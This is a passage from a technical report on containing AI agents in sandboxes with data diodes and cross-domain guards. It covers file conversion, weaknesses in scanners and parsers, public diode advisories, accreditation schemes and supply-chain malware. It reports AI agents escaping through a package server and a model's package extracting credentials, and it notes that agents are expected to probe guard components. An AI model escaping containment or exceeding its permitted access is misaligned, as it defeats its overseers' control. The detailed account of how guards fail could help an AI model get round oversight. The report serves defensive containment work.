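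The guard can convert the rest, but a converter normally has to load a pickle file to extract the weights, and loading the file runs any malicious code in it. The converter should therefore run on a disposable machine on the source side, with no network access and no secrets. A separate verifier then checks the resulting safetensors file. Malicious code could take over the converter and change the model's weights, but the verifier would let only a correctly formed safetensors file through. Attackers have reason to target converters, and *PickleBall* cites research on hijacking the conversion of models to safetensors on Hugging Face.

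A restricted loader, which permits only approved operations, makes conversion safer but also rejects some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a loader of this kind, failed to load 51 of 252 benign models in its own evaluation, 36 of which were based on YOLO, a family of object detectors.

Converting the weights to safetensors doesn't always make the model safe to load. Some models come with their own Python code, which the guard has to treat as software. The weights may also produce harmful behaviour, which no check of the file's structure would reveal.

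### Why software is different

A guard can't do for a Python package what it does for a spreadsheet. The argument goes as follows:

1. To make an item harmless without having to recognise an attack, a guard must rebuild it in a form that has no room for harmful instructions.
2. The rebuilt item is useful only if it keeps what the agent needs.
3. What the agent needs from software is its instructions.
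4. A form that can hold the instructions of ordinary software can also hold malicious ones, so rebuilding doesn't remove them.
5. The guard would have to predict what the program will do, and no method does this reliably for ordinary software.
6. A guard can reliably check whether a file is the one that somebody approved.

For software, a guard mostly checks identity and origin. It compares the package's name, version and hash with an approved list and verifies any signature. Confidence that the package is harmless depends on how well somebody examined it before adding it to the list.

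The fourth premise has exceptions. Some languages are so limited that a checker can rule out certain kinds of harm. The Linux kernel, for example, accepts small programs in a format called eBPF only after a checker confirms that they will finish and access only permitted memory. A guard could accept such programs after a similar check, but the packages on PyPI and npm are written in general-purpose languages.

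Theory and practice both support the fifth premise. Fred Cohen, who described the digital diode in 1988, showed earlier in the 1980s that no program can detect every virus without making mistakes. His result still allows for detectors that are right most of the time. A harder practical problem is that harm depends on context. For example, a backup tool and a program that steals data both read every file and send copies to another computer.

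A guard can still narrow what it lets in. It can reject Python source distributions and accept only wheels. It can also unpack a container image and compare its files with the hashes of known operating system packages, so that someone has to examine only the unfamiliar files. Both measures reduce the reviewer's work, but the approved programs cross unchanged.

### Can rebuilding, scanning or trial runs close the gap?

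The operator could instead compile software from its source code rather than import finished programs. If the result is identical to the published program, and the operator's own compiler is trustworthy, the operator knows that nobody inserted anything during the publisher's build. This helps with compiled programs, but not if the malicious code is in the source. It adds little for packages written entirely in Python or JavaScript, which usually run from source or something close to it. Compiling can also run code from the package, so the build machine needs its own sandbox.

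Scanning is the second possibility, and pickle files show how hard it is. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners:

- PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models.
- Fickling wrongly flagged nearly every benign model it scanned.
- ModelScan raised few false alarms but could scan only about 70% of the files.

None of the three could scan a set of malicious files that exploited differences in how scanners and machine-learning software open packaged models. A guard that blocks whatever it can't inspect would have stopped those files. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the pickle files in the study as unsafe, but the researchers classed all 21 as benign.

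DITTO, the researchers' own scanner, did much better. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the 959 benign ones. An operator importing 1,000 harmless pickle models would have to review about seven false alarms with DITTO and about 250 with PickleScan. But even if the 92 models were a random sample of attacks, DITTO could still miss about 3% of attacks. Attackers also don't choose at random, and can revise a file until a scanner accepts it. Ordinary packages are probably harder to scan than model files, because legitimate packages do a much wider range of things.

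A third option is trial execution. The Australian Signals Directorate requires gateways to run imported executables automatically in a sandbox and look for suspicious behaviour, such as network traffic or changes to system settings. This can catch a package that attacks on installation, but it can miss code that waits for a particular date, machine or input, or library code that runs only when another program calls it. The trial sandbox also has to be secure, since Claude Mythos 5's PyPI package extracted credentials from a security company that was checking it for malware.

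Together these methods make a successful attack less likely, and an operator should use them before approving a package, but a package that passes all of them may still be malicious. New Zealand's rules are stricter than Australia's on this point. GCSB requires agencies with classified systems to block all incoming executables and active content, and makes no provision for a trial run. It also recommends an exceptions process for agencies with a valid need for a blocked file type. An agent sandbox under these rules would need exceptions for nearly all its software.

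A guard that mainly compares hashes adds protection even when the installer already checks hash pins, because the agent can't edit the guard's list or turn off its checks. The hashes have to come from a separate source, since an attacker who replaces a package can also replace a hash that travels with it. The list also needs updating whenever a new version contains a security fix. If a program on the source side approves each new release automatically, the guard will also let in malicious releases.

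## Publicly recorded failures of diodes and guards

Military and intelligence bodies are the main users of diodes and guards, and they rarely publish their failures. Findings about commercial products can also be restricted at first. *Fox DataDiode Proxy Server CSRF Vulnerability* (2014), an advisory from the US government agency CISA about a Dutch data diode, first went to users of a secure portal. Isolated networks are also hard to observe from outside. Antivirus companies learn about new malware partly from reports sent by customers' computers, and ESET (2021), a Slovak antivirus company, points out that air-gapped computers send none.

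Attacks on air-gapped networks can go unreported for years. In December 2021, ESET reviewed all 17 malware frameworks then known to attack such networks. The review did not include the tools of GoldenJackal, an espionage group that had been targeting isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus since at least August 2019. ESET described that attack only in 2024.

A lack of reports about a diode or guard is weak evidence that it is safe. The security vendor OPSWAT (2021) compared more than 30 diode products in a buyer's guide, but the clearest public advisories concern only three product lines. This may be because diodes have few flaws or because few outsiders have looked for them. JFrog's list of known flaws grew quickly in 2026, probably because people had started looking more closely.

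### The servers on either side of a diode

The 2014 advisory concerns the proxy server that handles traffic for Fox-IT's Fox DataDiode. A flaw in the server's administration web page could let an attacker trick an administrator into adding accounts or changing permissions. The attacker could then take over the proxy server on whichever network they could already reach, and perhaps stop the flow of data. According to CISA, the diode itself was unaffected, and data could still flow only in the direction the hardware allows. The flaw scored 4.3 out of 10 for severity, and CISA knew of no public exploit for it. The remedy was a new software version and new passwords for every account.

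Ianis Bernard of NATO found more serious flaws in the same product's software in 2022. One could crash the receiving server, and another could let an attacker reach files outside the folder meant for transfers. NCC Group's *Software Vulnerability Report* (2023), from Fox-IT's parent company at the time, says the second flaw mattered only if the customer used file transfers, and that no data could have leaked in any scenario. It also says the repair came less than a month after Bernard's report, but the dates it gives are six weeks apart. NVD's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), an entry in the US database of software flaws, says the file flaw could let a remote attacker run code on the receiving server. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-47526* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

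The maker's account and the databases' accounts can both be right. If the diode imports packages, malicious code on the receiving server can't send anything back through it. But filling a package mirror is a file transfer, so the condition the maker offered as reassurance would not apply. The receiving server also handles every package on its way to the sandbox, so anyone who controls it can replace them. Checking packages against hashes pinned from a separate source would detect the replacements.

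Arbit (2022) reported flaws in the "pitcher", the server that sends data into its diode. In some configurations an attacker could gain full control of this server. Arbit noted that data could still flow only one way, because hardware enforces the direction. An attacker who controlled the pitcher of an import diode could choose what enters the sandbox. On an export diode the pitcher is on the agent's side, so an agent that took it over could skip any checks that the pitcher performs on outgoing results.

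INCIBE's *CVE-2024-6445* (2024) lists a file-path flaw in DataFlowX's DataDiodeX, with a severity of 7.5. INCIBE does not state whether data could have flowed backwards.

Operators fix such flaws by installing the maker's update, and they can reduce the risk by keeping management pages off ordinary networks. An update for the sandbox side has to cross the boundary, so a known flaw may stay unpatched there longer than on a machine with an internet connection.

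### Two readings of one file

Public advisories about military guards are even harder to find. Most evidence about how filters fail comes from ordinary software that does a similar job.

A filter protects a program only if both read a file the same way. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains that the installer uv could unpack a ZIP archive differently from installers that use Python's standard ZIP reader. Python packages are often distributed as ZIP archives called wheels, so a scanner could have approved one set of files while uv unpacked another. PyPI now rejects archives built to exploit the difference, and has no evidence that anyone used PyPI to do so.

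A hash pin would not have helped, because both programs read the same bytes. Astral, which makes uv, fixed its installer but warned that others may need similar changes. It also urged users of package indexes other than PyPI to check those sources themselves. An operator who fills a mirror from such an index should do the same, because PyPI's new checks cover only PyPI.

This was not an isolated case. Alpha-Omega (2025), an open-source security project, reviewed several flaws in how Python and its packaging tools have handled ZIP and tar archives since 2024. In November, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, described a related problem with file names in *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (2026). Several archive tools and packaging systems treated two names as different when Apple's file system treated them as the same.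 An attacker could use the mismatch to overwrite a file the tool was supposed to protect. Several vendors have issued fixes.

Documents have the same weakness. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites earlier research in which people saw one text in a PDF while online services extracted another. A reviewer could therefore approve a harmless page while the agent received different text. Reading the extracted text is safer, because that is what the agent will get.

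Programs that read pickle files can also interpret the same file differently. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) looks for these differences with differential testing, which gives the same input to two or more readers and flags any difference in the results. A guard with independent filters can do the same with live traffic and block any file for which the filters give different results.

In all these cases, the fault was in a program that interpreted a file. A working diode would still have delivered the ambiguous file, because it was travelling in the permitted direction. The usual remedies are to reject files that can be interpreted in more than one way, or to convert every file and deliver only the converted copy, so that the original never reaches a second program.

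### Cleaning that leaves something behind

Vendors often call tools that sanitise or rebuild files "content disarm and reconstruction", and OPSWAT sells one for use with one-way gateways. Failures are better documented in web software than in cross-domain products.

DOMPurify, a widely used open-source tool, strips scripts out of web content before a browser displays it. In 2020 the security researcher Michał Bentkowski showed that a script could survive the cleaning, because the browser parsed the cleaned text into a different structure from the one DOMPurify had checked. DOMPurify's developers fixed the flaw in a new version.

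Software that cleans incoming files can also let an attacker in. The code-hosting platform GitLab used a program called ExifTool to remove metadata from uploaded images. In 2021, researchers found that a malicious image could exploit a flaw in ExifTool to run commands on GitLab's server, and attackers exploited the flaw on unpatched servers later that year. Trying to clean the image on the same server exposed that server to the attack.

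These failures weaken the case for relying on a cleaner alone, though they don't affect the direction of a link. A cleaner has to recognise everything dangerous in a format, which includes anticipating how the receiving program might interpret it. The standard remedy is an isolated converter with a separate verifier.

### Drives that go around the boundary

The best-documented attacks on isolated networks used USB drives and didn't involve a faulty diode or guard. All 17 malware frameworks in ESET's 2021 review crossed the air gap this way. Usually, malware on an internet-connected computer copied malicious code onto a USB drive when somebody plugged one in. In rarer cases, the attack didn't use a connected computer, which suggested to ESET that the attackers had a collaborator on site. About half of the frameworks could only carry stolen data out, while the others could also bring commands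 in.

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes an attack on an embassy in which a drive carried information about an isolated computer back to a connected one, which sent it to the attackers. The drive then returned with more programs to run. The embassy's staff were in effect a slow two-way network link, much like a pair of diodes facing opposite ways. GoldenJackal later used a second set of tools against a government organisation in a European Union country at various times between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET thought it quite unusual for one group to deploy two such toolsets within five years.

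Kaspersky's *A new attack on secure USB drives* (2024) describes a drive that a government body in Southeast Asia had developed for moving files safely between sensitive computers. Attackers had put malicious code into the drive's access software, where it could steal files from the protected section and spread to other drives of the same type. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. The group's tools could use removable media to relay commands and data between connected and isolated computers (Park, *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, 2026). Park identifies no isolated network that the group breached, so the campaign is better evidence of the group's intent than of its success.

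In these attacks, the component that fails is the drive carrying the data or the computer that trusts it. A reusable drive doesn't enforce one-way transfer, because a computer that can read it can usually write to it too. ESET recommends disabling USB ports wherever possible, cleaning drives before they enter the isolated network, and preventing computers from running programs directly from them. It also advises keeping email off the connected computers, since attackers often start with malicious messages.

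Drives used to carry an offline mirror into a sandbox by hand can also carry data back out. An operator can prevent this by never taking a drive back to the source side, or by replacing the drives with an import diode.

### Timing and physical emissions

A computer can also leak data through side effects of its operation, such as heat, sound, radio waves or power use. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated in October 2026, in which malware already on an isolated computer could send out data by changing the power at its USB ports. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published many demonstrations of such leaks.

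A channel that uses a machine's emissions bypasses a diode without reversing it. The fault, if there is one, lies in the surrounding room or equipment, which lets somebody pick up the signal. The standard remedies are shielding, distance and limits on what people may bring near the machine. Governments group their rules on these emissions under the name TEMPEST.

These channels need malware on the isolated computer and a receiver that can detect its signal. In 2021 ESET knew of alleged attacks that had used them, but of no peer-reviewed public analysis of one, so it advised defenders to deal with USB drives first. That is sensible advice for most operators of agent sandboxes, but a sandbox in a shared data centre may share a computer with other customers. In 2009 Thomas Ristenpart and colleagues showed that two customers' virtual machines on the same computer in Amazon's cloud could signal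 to each other through shared hardware. Giving the sandbox its own physical machine would remove that channel, which a diode on the network cable would not affect.

Timing leaks can also arise inside a boundary device that returns acknowledgements, such as the NRL Pump, whose one-way property is incomplete by design.

### How far the cases support trust in the hardware

None of these cases shows data crossing a hardware diode in the wrong direction. This fits the common claim that failures occur in the components around the one-way hardware, not in the hardware itself, but the public cases alone cannot establish it. Three of the four diode advisories include a statement that the hardware still passed data only one way, and two of those statements come from the maker or its parent company.

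Three flaws is also a very small sample. Even if 63% of all diode flaws were in the one-way hardware, a random sample of three would include no hardware flaw about one time in 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The sample isn't random either. Software flaws come with version numbers and updates, so they fit easily into public databases. If someone at an intelligence agency connected a forgotten second cable, or found a receiving part that could also transmit, probably no one would publish an advisory.

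Physical inspection is still a better reason to trust a simple optical diode than the public cases, which add a little support. The cases give less support to devices in which a programmable chip sets the direction of data flow.

The same cases give much stronger evidence that the parts around the hardware need attention. Researchers have found serious flaws in diode servers and file readers, and spies have repeatedly used removable drives. Still, past attacks may not predict which of these parts an agent would attack. Human spies designed the 17 frameworks in ESET's review to steal documents, and all of them targeted Windows, whereas agents' sandboxes commonly run Linux. OpenAI's agents targeted the package server because they could reach it and it was connected to something they were trying to get. An agent in a sandbox can also reach the receiving server of an import diode, so an operator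 should expect agents to probe it.

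## How guards and diodes are approved

Governments don't wait for public advisories before deciding whether to trust a guard or a diode. They have specialists attack it first, and they make an official answerable for connecting it. Vendors tend to call every stage of this work "certification", which blurs three separate activities:

- Certifying a product. Evaluators examine the product and confirm in a certificate that it does what its maker claims.
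- Testing a product against a standard. A laboratory tries to break the product and checks it against requirements that somebody other than the maker wrote.
- Accrediting an installation. An official decides that one device, configured in one way, may connect two particular networks for a stated purpose.

According to Loughry's Oxford thesis, *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems* (2014), accreditors also take responsibility for the residual risk, which is the risk that testing has not removed. They have to examine the whole installation as well as the device. In Story and den Besten's laboratory, for example, an ordinary Ethernet cable joined the same two computers as the diode. A certificate for that diode could have been accurate, but no official should have accredited the installation to protect secrets.

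### The American route

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the US National Security Agency (NSA), writes the security requirements for American cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing. It also researches threats to these devices, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Its requirements, called Raise the Bar, were first published in 2018, according to Green Hills Software, which makes secure operating systems. The office updates them each year, and they apply to every cross-domain solution that the US government operates or sells to foreign militaries, according to the Pentagon briefing *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024). A White House memorandum in January 2022 required agencies to report their progress towards meeting Raise the Bar and any funding shortfalls that prevented it, so some guards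 in use evidently did not meet the requirements.

The full requirements are on restricted government websites, and outsiders know them mainly through vendors' summaries. The nearest public equivalent is AC-4, the control on information flow in NIST's catalogue. In its basic form, AC-4 only requires an organisation to enforce the rules it has approved about where information may go. Optional additions are more specific, and include the independent filters and the single line of filters that guards use, as well as hardware that enforces one-way flow. An official supplement, called an overlay, adapts the catalogue's controls to cross-domain solutions. Assessors use AC-4 as a checklist, but NIST itself doesn't test or approve products against it.

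The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015), Instruction 8540.01, sets the approval process for military networks. The policy is older than Raise the Bar and names a predecessor of the NSA's office, but Adam still presented it as the governing policy in 2024. Networks that carry the most sensitive intelligence may follow a different process. The main steps are as follows.

1. Establish the need. An organisation that wants to connect two networks first contacts its cross-domain support office, which may conclude that it doesn't need a connection at all. If an existing shared service can do the job, the organisation has to use that.

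2. Choose a device. The NSA's office keeps a baseline list of products that have passed laboratory testing. An organisation that wants to use anything else needs a letter of exception and a plan for moving to a listed product.

3. Test it in a laboratory. This step applies to new products, new filters and significant changes to security settings. The testers read the documentation, visit the maker, install the product and learn to use it before they attack it, according to an earlier version of the briefing by Adam. A full assessment covers every feature, including those the customer doesn't plan to use, while a "delta" assessment covers only what has changed since the last test. The NSA conducts or oversees attempts to defeat the product's security features.

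4. Add it to the list. A product that passes can join the baseline list if its maker also commits to supporting it. Products that lose support or develop serious security problems go on a "sunset" list, and their owners have to replace them by an agreed date.

5. Test the installation. The owner must first deal with every high-risk finding from the laboratory. Assessors then check the device's settings and surroundings where it will operate, and may bring in a team that plays the part of an attacker.

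6. Authorise it twice. An authorising official decides whether the risk to the organisation's own system is acceptable. A separate body decides for the whole department, because a bad connection also endangers other people's networks. The second authorisation lasts up to three years, and may be shorter if the risk is higher.

7. Keep watching. The authorising official reviews the system each year, and inspectors visit at least every three years. Owners have to get changes approved before making them. If somebody finds a device running without approval or with the wrong settings, commanders must be told at once so that they can decide whether to disconnect it.

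A faster route for urgent military needs can produce an interim authorisation within 24 to 48 hours. The full decision comes after the device is already in use.

### A recent approval, and what approval costs

On November 20, 2025, Owl Cyber Defense announced in *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025) that its XD Bridge ST guard had achieved "certification". In the terms used above, the guard had passed its laboratory assessment and joined the baseline list. Each buyer on a military network still needs a site assessment and both authorisations. The product combines a built-in diode with a series of filters. The company says it can be used to deliver software to isolated systems, which is close to what an agent sandbox needs.

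Listing is also a separate stage. Owl Cyber Defense's *NCDSMO Certified XD Vision* announced that another of the company's products was "certified" while its addition to the list was still pending.

Public figures for time and cost are rough. Owl Cyber Defense calls the laboratory assessment a "months-long process", and its *Cross Domain Solution Assessment & Authorization* puts the whole route to authorisation at months or years. Adam told military buyers that a completely new guard would take at least two to five years and cost millions of dollars, and advised them to buy a listed product if they could. Loughry wrote in 2014 of projects that took years and cost hundreds of thousands or millions of pounds. One product in that study failed a Common Criteria evaluation, but a later version passed American government testing in August 2010, after a project that had begun by 2009.

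Raise the Bar has probably added to the expense. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicted that costs would rise, performance would be affected and some vendors would leave the market. Owl sells products that meet the requirements, so it had little reason to exaggerate those drawbacks.

### Common Criteria, NATO, Britain and Australia

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying security products. Its assurance levels, which run from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly evaluators checked the maker's claims. At EAL4 they review the design as well as testing the product, and at EAL7 the maker has to support the design with formal mathematical methods. A plus sign means that the evaluators did some work beyond the stated level. A high level doesn't mean that the claims cover everything a buyer cares about. For example, Fox-IT's diode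 earned a certificate at the highest level for its one-way hardware, but the certificate did not cover the proxy software in which researchers later found flaws.

The same caution applies to vendors' lists of approvals. Everfox's *Compliance and Accreditations* places the company's diode and its High Speed Guard on the American list, and reports a Common Criteria level of EAL4+ for its Data Guard. Everfox lists only ISO 9001, Cyber Essentials and JOSCAR for its High Speed Verifier, the programmable chip that checks simplified files. Those schemes assess a company's quality management, basic IT security and standing as a defence supplier, not how well the chip checks files.

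NATO keeps a catalogue of security products for its members. The entry *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE* records a 2026 Common Criteria certificate and Danish certification for material up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest classification. Each installation still needs its own accreditation to make sure that the risks and countermeasures suit that use. NATO also warns of a backlog, so a product missing from the catalogue may be waiting for an entry.

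British practice relies less on passing a fixed test. Under Principles Based Assurance, a maker must argue explicitly that its product meets stated security goals and provide evidence, as RISCS's *Assurance by Principle* (2023) explains. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross-domain product assurance to support Acubed IT’s entry into international markets* (2026) describes one such assessment, which took several months at a facility approved by Britain's NCSC. The assessors gave their view of the product's risks instead of a pass or fail. This tells a buyer more than a pass would, but the buyer needs enough expertise to interpret it. NCC Group did the assessment itself, and its account quotes only its own consultant and staff of the satisfied customer.

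For new designs, the NCSC's May 2026 guidance largely replaces the principles in its older scheme. There were 13, each describing protection against one type of attack, and assessors applied them to a specific use, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*. Digital Watch reports that they remain part of Principles Based Assurance in the medium term, so a British buyer may encounter both the old principles and the new guidance for some years.

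Australia expects government agencies to use a cross-domain solution when a connection involves at least one network classified SECRET or TOP SECRET. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of bringing public data into a SECRET analysis system, which resembles importing a package mirror. It also considers cross-domain solutions suitable for other connections that need especially strong enforcement, so an unclassified agent sandbox could qualify because of its risk. Agencies planning a cross-domain solution must consult the Directorate and follow its directions.

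All five arrangements appear to be in use, though some of their documents are old.

| Scheme | What it covers | Result | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Raise the Bar | Products and their use | Baseline listing, then authorisation of each site | New listing announced November 2025 |
| Common Criteria | A product, against its maker's claims | Certificate with a level | Certificate for Arbit's diode, 2026 |
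| NATO catalogue | Products approved elsewhere | Catalogue entry | Arbit entry updated May 2026 |
| British Principles Based Assurance | A product, against principles | Assessment of risk | Case published April 2026 |
| Australian manual | Gateways and guards in use | Authorisation of a system | New edition June 2026 |

NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025), which supports the British scheme, is due for review each year.

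### What would carry over to an agent sandbox

There appears to be no public record of an AI laboratory using an accredited guard to supply an agent sandbox. The nearest parallel is the US Defense Information Systems Agency, which received approval in June 2025 to use Amazon's cross-domain solution to move data from an unclassified software-development system to a classified one. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) reports that staff had previously relied on methods such as burning CDs. The case shows that an accredited guard can serve software developers, but not how well it would contain thousands of agents trying to escape.

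An AI company could buy a suitable product, although export controls apply to some, including XD Bridge ST. But it couldn't get accreditation, because no government official has the job of accepting the risks of a private company's sandbox. The company would have to appoint somebody with the authority to refuse a connection and to shut one down. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, British guidance on industrial control systems, already recommends something similar outside classified work, with a named senior risk owner for each new connection.

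At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 2026 outage didn't know what responders had found in June. A named risk owner might still have made the wrong decision, but should have received both sets of findings.

Re-testing after a change might have helped as well, because agents got through OpenAI's rebuilt package server within two days. Under the American rules, an owner has to get a change approved before making it, and a big enough change sends the product back to the laboratory. An independent tester might not have found the particular flaw the agents used, but after what happened in May, it was obvious to test whether the server could still be made to contact outside addresses.

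The American rules also offer a model for checking large numbers of sandboxes. The approving body can authorise copies of one installation if they have the same hardware, software, settings, data types and filters. The owner has to prove that the copies are identical and keep track of each one. An AI company could have testers examine one sandbox design thoroughly, then check automatically that every new sandbox matches it.

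Fixed data types and independent filters are easy to apply to datasets, documentation and model weights. Software is harder to handle this way. Guards are approved on the assumption that their job will stay much the same, but PyPI alone receives about 75,000 new files a week, and no laboratory could reassess a guard for each one.

A guard doesn't need a new approval each time the allowed packages change if the operator keeps the list of packages outside the guard. The guard could accept only Python wheels whose hashes appear on a signed list. Even if the operator added packages every day, the list's format and the rule for checking it would rarely change. The laboratory could then approve the guard once, and the operator would need separate controls on who signs the list.

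A harder problem is that the untrusted party may be on the side the guard protects. Accreditors consider insider threats, and Adam lists malicious users and administrators among them. But the people on a classified network have passed background checks and can go to prison for leaking. An agent has passed no comparable check, and an operator may run tens of thousands of copies, each with time to search for flaws.

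The Department of Defense requires a cross-domain solution to be managed from the "controlling domain", the network that bears the greater risk and sets the stricter policy. When public data enters a secret network, that is normally the secret one. The rule is sensible for military networks, but an operator who copied it for an agent sandbox might put the guard's management page inside the sandbox, where the agent could attack it. It would be safer to manage the guard from a third network that neither the sandbox nor the internet can reach. Testers should also start some of their attacks from inside the sandbox, with the same tools and credentials as an agent.

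### Does periodic assessment keep pace?

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that make a three-year authorisation look very long. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers considered likely threats, reviewed the design's security and did not plant a way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

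The speed of improvement matters more than the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI also tested, never succeeded. In April, a model had only just beaten AISI's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. An authorisation granted that month could still be valid in April 2029. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience rather than wait for their next scheduled review.

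The test favoured the models because AISI had switched off their safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave them a head start. Zero Energy was also a company network rather than an accredited guard, and it contained far more software for an attacker to explore. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But before releasing the model, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the company's "Critical" level, which includes finding and exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help. None of these models seems to have been publicly tested against a guard that meets Raise the Bar.

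Defenders of the existing schemes can reply that the schemes were always designed for capable attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) names foreign intelligence services among the threats that cross-domain systems must address, and such services can find zero-days too. Raise the Bar changes every year, the NSA itself tests new products by attacking them, and inspectors may return before an authorisation expires. The designs also include several independent filters because their designers expect some component to fail.

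This reply works well for the design of guards and diodes, but less well for the timing of assessments. Some findings stay true as attackers improve. If an inspector confirms that a diode has no return fibre, even a better model can't send data back through it, and the finding holds until somebody changes the equipment. A small verifier for a simple format may also be short enough to check completely. But when testers spend months attacking a large file converter and find nothing, they learn only that people with their skills and tools didn't find a flaw in that time, and a model released a month later might quickly find one.

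So it makes little sense to test every part of a guard on the same schedule. An operator could inspect the diode whenever somebody touches the cabling, and attack the converter again whenever a stronger model appears. An AI company can afford to test often. AISI's median cost for a GPT-6.2 Astra run was $168, so nightly runs would cost about $61,000 a year, although a hardened guard might need much longer runs than a company network.

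AI companies also have an advantage over governments here, because they can test a guard with a new model before anyone else has access to it. Ideally, the tester would be the model the guard is meant to contain, with its safeguards off, working on an isolated copy of the sandbox. If the model breaks out, the guard isn't good enough, but if it doesn't, the result is reassuring only if the model was really trying.

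## What harm mirrored content can still carry

Imported files can do harm after they arrive, even if the import diode works perfectly, the guard beside it compares every hash correctly, and no second cable bypasses them. A package may contain malware, and somebody may have tampered with a dataset or model file. A document may contain instructions aimed at the agent. A library may have a flaw that its maker has already fixed in a release the mirror doesn't hold yet.

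### Malicious packages

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* counts more than 6,500 advisories about npm malware in the year to May 2026, or about 18 a day. Many malicious packages are ones no operator would knowingly approve. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (2026) describes nearly 800 with names that imitated well-known packages. A curated mirror leaves these out unless somebody mistypes a name on the approved list. It protects much less when an attacker takes over a popular package, because that package is probably already on the list.

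In September 2025 an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up login details, then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. Together, these packages are downloaded more than 2 billion times a week. The malicious versions stayed up for about two hours. JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history* reports that they were downloaded more than 2.5 million times, although the attacker made only about $500.

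Shai-Hulud, the first self-replicating worm on npm, appeared the same month. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of those developers' packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported over 500 infected packages. Dreizler's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) counted over 200 packages and over 500 versions, so CISA's figure may be the number of versions. A second form of the worm infected 796 packages in November, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

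In March 2026, malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models, were on PyPI for 46 minutes. Willison cites a count of 46,996 downloads in that time. In August, ChainDrop, a descendant of the Shai-Hulud worm, hit packages with a combined two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). According to the timeline in *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), the first infected release of a popular package appeared at 09:35 on August 4, and the first public warning came 43 minutes later. npm began removing releases at 10:39, but the worm was publishing faster than people could respond, and by 13:20 it had reached 444 packages and 2,212 versions. At 18:10, two infected releases were still the default downloads for their packages.

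Less popular malicious packages can stay on a registry for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole cloud credentials and was downloaded 37,100 times while it was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023.

Mirrors can keep malicious packages that PyPI has removed. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports over 4,500 malicious packages in PyPI's major mirrors, many of which had probably already been removed from PyPI. An operator therefore has to send deletions through the diode as well as new files.

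Of the malicious packages the same researchers newly found on PyPI, 94.4% attacked during installation. On npm, the July 2026 block on install scripts should have stopped ChainDrop for users who had the new version and kept its defaults. But malicious code can also run later, when a program uses the package. *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a September worm that spread through both registries and acted when the code ran normally.

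### What malware loses behind a diode

Most of the malware in these attacks steals credentials. Behind a perfect diode, the malware may still find credentials, but it can't send them to anyone or use them to publish infected packages. It also can't download further parts from the internet. ChainDrop normally had to download another program before its main code could run, so it would fail in a sealed sandbox unless that program was already there. The attacker can send new commands only by getting another file into the mirror.

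Cutting malware off from the network can also trigger damage. The November 2025 version of Shai-Hulud had a fallback that destroyed the user's files if it could neither spread nor send data out, and an import diode blocks both. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the evidence doesn't show that every infection ran the fallback. An operator can replace a wrecked sandbox from its image in minutes, but would lose any agent work not saved elsewhere.

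A diode can't stop malicious code from sabotaging the agent's work, because sabotage needs no outbound connection. The malicious code in chalk and debug replaced cryptocurrency wallet addresses in any web application that loaded it. If an agent had built such an application in a sealed sandbox, the code could have stayed harmless there, then redirected payments once people used the finished product. Malware could also falsify an experiment's results or add a weakness to the program the agent is writing. A network monitor would detect nothing unusual in either case.

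### Package names that models invent

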